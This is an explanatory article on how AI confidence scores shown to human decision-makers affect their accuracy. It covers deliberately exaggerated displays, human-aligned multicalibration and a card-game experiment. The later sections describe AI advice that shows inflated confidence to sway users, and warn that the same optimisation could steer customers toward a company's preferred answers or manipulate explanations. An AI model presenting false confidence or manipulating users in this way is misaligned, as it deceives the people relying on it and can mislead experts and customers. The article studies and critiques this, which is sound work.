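The experiment used four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions: choosing the period of a painting, naming the American city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, and guessing someone's income level from census data. Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale between the two answers, placing it further from the middle the surer they were. The advice then appeared as a mark on the same scale, and they could move their pointer again. They earned more for confident right answers and lost more for confident wrong ones. They knew the advice was about 80% accurate but got no feedback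 on individual questions.

The "AI" advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, and it was usually more confident on easy questions. Its expected calibration error across the four tasks was 0.074, which the researchers describe as roughly calibrated.

Vodrahalli and colleagues first collected almost 7,900 responses from 246 people to this advice and used them to train a model that predicts how people use it. People left their answer unchanged about half the time, so the model uses one small neural network to predict whether a person will change their answer and another to predict by how much. The inputs include the person's first answer, the advice and personal details such as age and education.

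They then looked for the display that would lead the modelled people to the best final answers. Let $A$ be the log-odds the AI gives to one of the two answers, negative if it favours the other. The displayed probability is

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}.$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change the confidence shown to users but not the AI's answer. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the confidence unchanged. A larger $\alpha$ moves the scores further from 50%, and $\beta$ sets the minimum displayed confidence. With $\beta = 1$, every recommendation appears with at least 73% confidence. If $\alpha$ stays at 1, an original confidence of 60% is then displayed as 80%, and 90% as 96%.

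The researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the predicted error of the final answers,

$$\sum_i \Bigl[(1 - p_i)\,L(r_i, y_i) + p_i\,L(\hat{r}_i, y_i)\Bigr],$$

where $r_i$ is the person's first answer, $p_i$ is the predicted chance that they will change it after seeing the altered advice, $\hat{r}_i$ is their predicted new answer and $y_i$ is the truth. The loss $L$ is large when someone is confident and wrong. The best display had a large $\beta$, so even doubtful advice looked fairly sure.

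### What the exaggeration gained

In simulation, the exaggerated display raised final accuracy by 1.9 points. The gain rose to 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate and fell to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited another 50 Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated advice. Those who saw the exaggerated advice were more accurate on nearly all of the tasks. The exaggerated advice also helped people in Britain, who had played no part in training the model, raising their accuracy by 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities, or 5.2 overall. Each task had only about 50 people split between the two displays, so the figure for any one task is rough, but the improvement in accuracy across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

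The largest gains came where the AI was furthest ahead of the people it advised.

| Task | People alone | AI | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 26 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 17 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 5 points |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | 8 points |

If people switch to the adviser's answer regardless of who is right, a 10-point increase in switching raises final accuracy by 2.6 points for the paintings but only half a point for sarcasm. Much of the benefit could therefore come from getting people to follow a better-informed adviser more often, without helping them recognize when to follow it.

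Another experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave the painting task to 100 people and added two displays that showed every recommendation with the same confidence, either moderate or very high, and so gave no sign of which answers were doubtful. After adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19 points with the original advice, 28.5 with the exaggerated advice, 26.5 with the constant moderate display and 29.1 with the constant high one. The groups had only 23 to 28 people, so the last three figures may not differ. But the exaggerated scores, which kept their original order, had no visible advantage over displays that never varied.

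Some of the exaggeration may also have been a correction. An average of many people's answers is often less confident than its accuracy warrants, because their doubts pull it toward the middle. The calibration error of 0.074 doesn't rule this out, since it combines the four tasks and doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the advice on paintings was underconfident at first, part of the gain on that task came from bringing the displayed confidence closer to the advice's actual accuracy.

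### How a false score can improve a decision

Suppose a user is right on 65% of questions, whatever confidence score the AI shows. The AI gives 100 answers at each of three scores, 60%, 70% and 90%, and all three scores are accurate. The user does best by accepting the AI's answers at 70% and 90% and keeping their own at 60%, which makes them right on 225 of the 300 questions.

Now suppose the user overrates their own judgement and accepts advice only when its score is more than 10 points above their own 65%. They reject the answers at 70% and end with 220 right. If the developer sets $\beta$ to 0.5, the three scores appear as 71%, 79% and 94%. The user now accepts the answers shown at 79% and 94%, which they should also have accepted at the original scores.

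| Scores on display | Right answers, user who demands more than 75% | Right answers, user who takes scores at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 90% (accurate) | 220 | 225 |
| 71%, 79%, 94% ($\beta = 0.5$) | 225 | 220 |
| 80%, 86%, 96% ($\beta = 1$) | 220 | 220 |

The exaggeration helps only if it matches the user's bias. With $\beta = 1$, the reluctant user also accepts the weakest answers, which cancels the entire gain from the milder exaggeration. A user who takes scores at face value does worse with either exaggeration than with the accurate display.

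Vodrahalli and colleagues applied the same transformation to everyone, although no single setting can suit every user. They point out that a developer who knew exactly how someone uses advice could tailor the display to that person, and that for some people the best display would be underconfident. In their example, a user who accepts advice at 55% confidence because they underrate themselves would do better if the AI's 60% appeared as 50%.

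Exaggeration also depends on calibration, because a developer has to know that a score of 70% means a 70% chance of being right before deciding how much to exaggerate it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore describe the best display for a miscalibrated system as the result of two steps, correcting the scores and then deliberately distorting them.

### Scores that take account of the user's confidence

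In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) propose an explanation for why an uncalibrated score could do better than a calibrated one, based on how the AI's score combines with what the user already thinks.

They assume that a rational person follows a monotone decision rule, becoming more willing to act as either their own confidence or the AI's rises. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when she and the AI are each 70% sure that treatment will help should also treat when both are 80% sure. They prove that, for some perfectly calibrated AI confidence scores, every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule.

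The table illustrates this with an invented example of 400 patients in groups of 100. It gives the number in each group who would benefit from a treatment.

| | AI shows 40% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks benefit is less likely | 60 | 30 |
| Doctor thinks benefit is more likely | 20 | 90 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the 200 patients shown at 40% would benefit, as would 120 of the 200 shown at 60%. The doctor's opinion is also informative, since 45% of the patients she doubts would benefit, compared with 55% of the others. If both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the two groups in which 60 and 90 of the 100 patients would benefit, and not the two in which 30 and 20 would. This is the right decision for 300 of the 400 patients. But it means treating patients when both the doctor and the AI are doubtful, and not treating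 them when only one is hopeful. A doctor who follows a monotone rule can do no better than to treat only when both are hopeful, which is right for 280 patients.

Calibration allows this because it is measured on average over all patients with the same score. The 40% is correct for the column as a whole but badly wrong for each half.

The condition that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose instead is human alignment. Whenever the user's confidence and the AI's score are both at least as high in one group as in another, the true rate should be at least as high too. They measure departures from it with the maximum alignment error,

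$$\text{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \bigl[P(Y{=}1 \mid a, h) - P(Y{=}1 \mid a', h')\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the user's confidence, $a$ is the AI's score and $Y = 1$ means that the outcome occurs. In the example the error is 0.40, because the benefit rate falls from 60% to 20% when the doctor becomes more hopeful and the AI's score stays the same. If no such reversals exist, some monotone rule is as good as the best possible rule. If the reversals are small, some monotone rule comes close.

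A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately at each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The system first asks the doctor what she thinks. For the patients she doubts, it then shows 60% instead of 40%, and 30% instead of 60%. For the others, it shows 20% instead of 40%, and 90% instead of 60%. She can take these numbers at face value and treat whenever they exceed 50%, which makes her right for 300 patients. Unlike a monotone correction, this method improves discrimination, because it adds the doctor's own judgement to the score.

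It also needs more data, including records of how confident users were before they saw the AI. With three levels of user confidence and eight bins of scores, a developer must estimate 24 rates, which takes nearly 8,000 answers at about 320 per rate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of confidence levels and to the inverse square of the error the developer will tolerate, so halving the error takes at least four times as many answers.

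The researchers checked the theory on about 15,000 answers from 471 Americans, collected on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues had used. The city task was almost perfectly aligned, and was the only one where people with advice separated the two outcomes better than the AI did alone. The income task had the worst alignment, with a maximum error of about 0.30. These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence because there were only four tasks, which differ in many other ways. The researchers also urge caution about their conclusions.

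### Testing alignment with a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, followed up with an experiment on 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and said how likely it was to be red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise both answers. They earned a point worth 12 pence for each right guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

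Three groups of about 100 people had the same perfectly calibrated AI, and the researchers changed alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, if the pile had more red cards than the AI's score implied, the game favoured black cards among the 21 it showed. The cards therefore tended to mislead people about the same piles on which the AI's score was off. The bias ran the other way in another group, and the third saw an unbiased sample. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the poorly aligned group and 0.10 and 0.06 in the other two.

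When people's first guess was the worse bet, those in the two better-aligned groups ended with the better bet more often than those in the poorly aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's score, because the groups also saw different cards. In the poorly aligned group, the AI less often contradicted a mistaken first guess, so people had fewer chances to correct it.

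A fourth group provides a cleaner test of changing only the display. Its members saw cards chosen in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's scores to users' confidence, using data from another 302 people. This reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the rate of good final bets by about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was very strong when the first guess was good, but weak when it was bad. The gain was also much smaller than the comparison between differently informed groups might suggest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer bins or more data to bring larger gains.

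### The dispute over deliberate exaggeration

Vodrahalli and colleagues treated each person's way of using advice as fixed, but they acknowledge that real users may adapt. Users who get feedback probably will adapt, as people did with the overconfident AI that Li and Steyvers tested, although its scores were unusually easy to learn from. If a true 60% is displayed as 80%, a user needs to see about 47 outcomes at that score to detect the gap reliably. A user who then mentally corrects the score, but still wants a 10-point margin before following the advice, will respond as if the score had never been exaggerated.

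A user who learns the true rates loses little from exaggeration, because the scores keep their order and carry the same information. But high scores become harder to tell apart, since a true 90% and a true 95% appear as 96% and 98% when $\beta$ is 1. Users also see more confident errors than the display leads them to expect, because one in ten answers shown at 96% is wrong instead of one in 25. In the betting game, a run of confident errors made people bet less for the rest of the session, so exaggeration meant to increase reliance could reduce it.

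Wrong advice also becomes more persuasive when it looks more certain, as Fregosi and colleagues found with their confidence labels. The behaviour model that Vodrahalli and colleagues trained likewise predicts that people are most likely to move their pointer when the advice is confident and wrong. Across their four tasks, the extra good advice that people accepted outweighed the extra bad advice, but the AI was more accurate than the participants in every task, and none of the participants were experts. For a specialist who is right more often than the AI, the same display would lower accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues reply that where mistakes are especially harmful, a developer can choose a loss function that penalises them more heavily. That helps only if the developer knows how harmful the mistakes are and how these particular users behave.

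Exaggeration may also affect how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomised experiment that users' confidence in their own judgement moves toward the confidence the AI displays. Vodrahalli and colleagues count greater confidence in right answers as a benefit, and in their tests it rose along with accuracy. But the same influence would also make people surer of the wrong answers they adopt, and less likely to check them.

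The most serious concern is manipulation. In the formula for choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $y_i$ is the right answer. A company could replace it with the answer it wants customers to choose, then use the same model and optimisation to steer them toward its own products. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) extends the approach from confidence scores to the explanations an AI gives. Li and colleagues warn that manipulation could harm users making high-stakes decisions, and ask whether rules should require displayed confidence to match accuracy or allow well-intentioned adjustments.

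Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead its users. They say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use, although they think an accurate enough model of behaviour could make them so. They also compare the exaggerated score to a nudge, a change in presentation that helps people understand what a probability of 70% means. The comparison is reasonable for a larger font or a brighter colour, which don't change the number. Deliberate exaggeration does change it, so a display of 80% gives users a false figure for how often the AI is right.

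Developers have more honest ways to help people who underweight advice. They could show users how their own accuracy compares with the AI's, or help them judge their own answers better, as Ma and colleagues did. The multicalibrated score that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose also adapts to the user, but it remains true, since 60 of every 100 patients whose displayed score is 60% do benefit. An outside auditor with records of scores and outcomes could verify that. The auditor could also detect any exaggerated display, but could not tell whether the developer had exaggerated for the users' benefit or its own.
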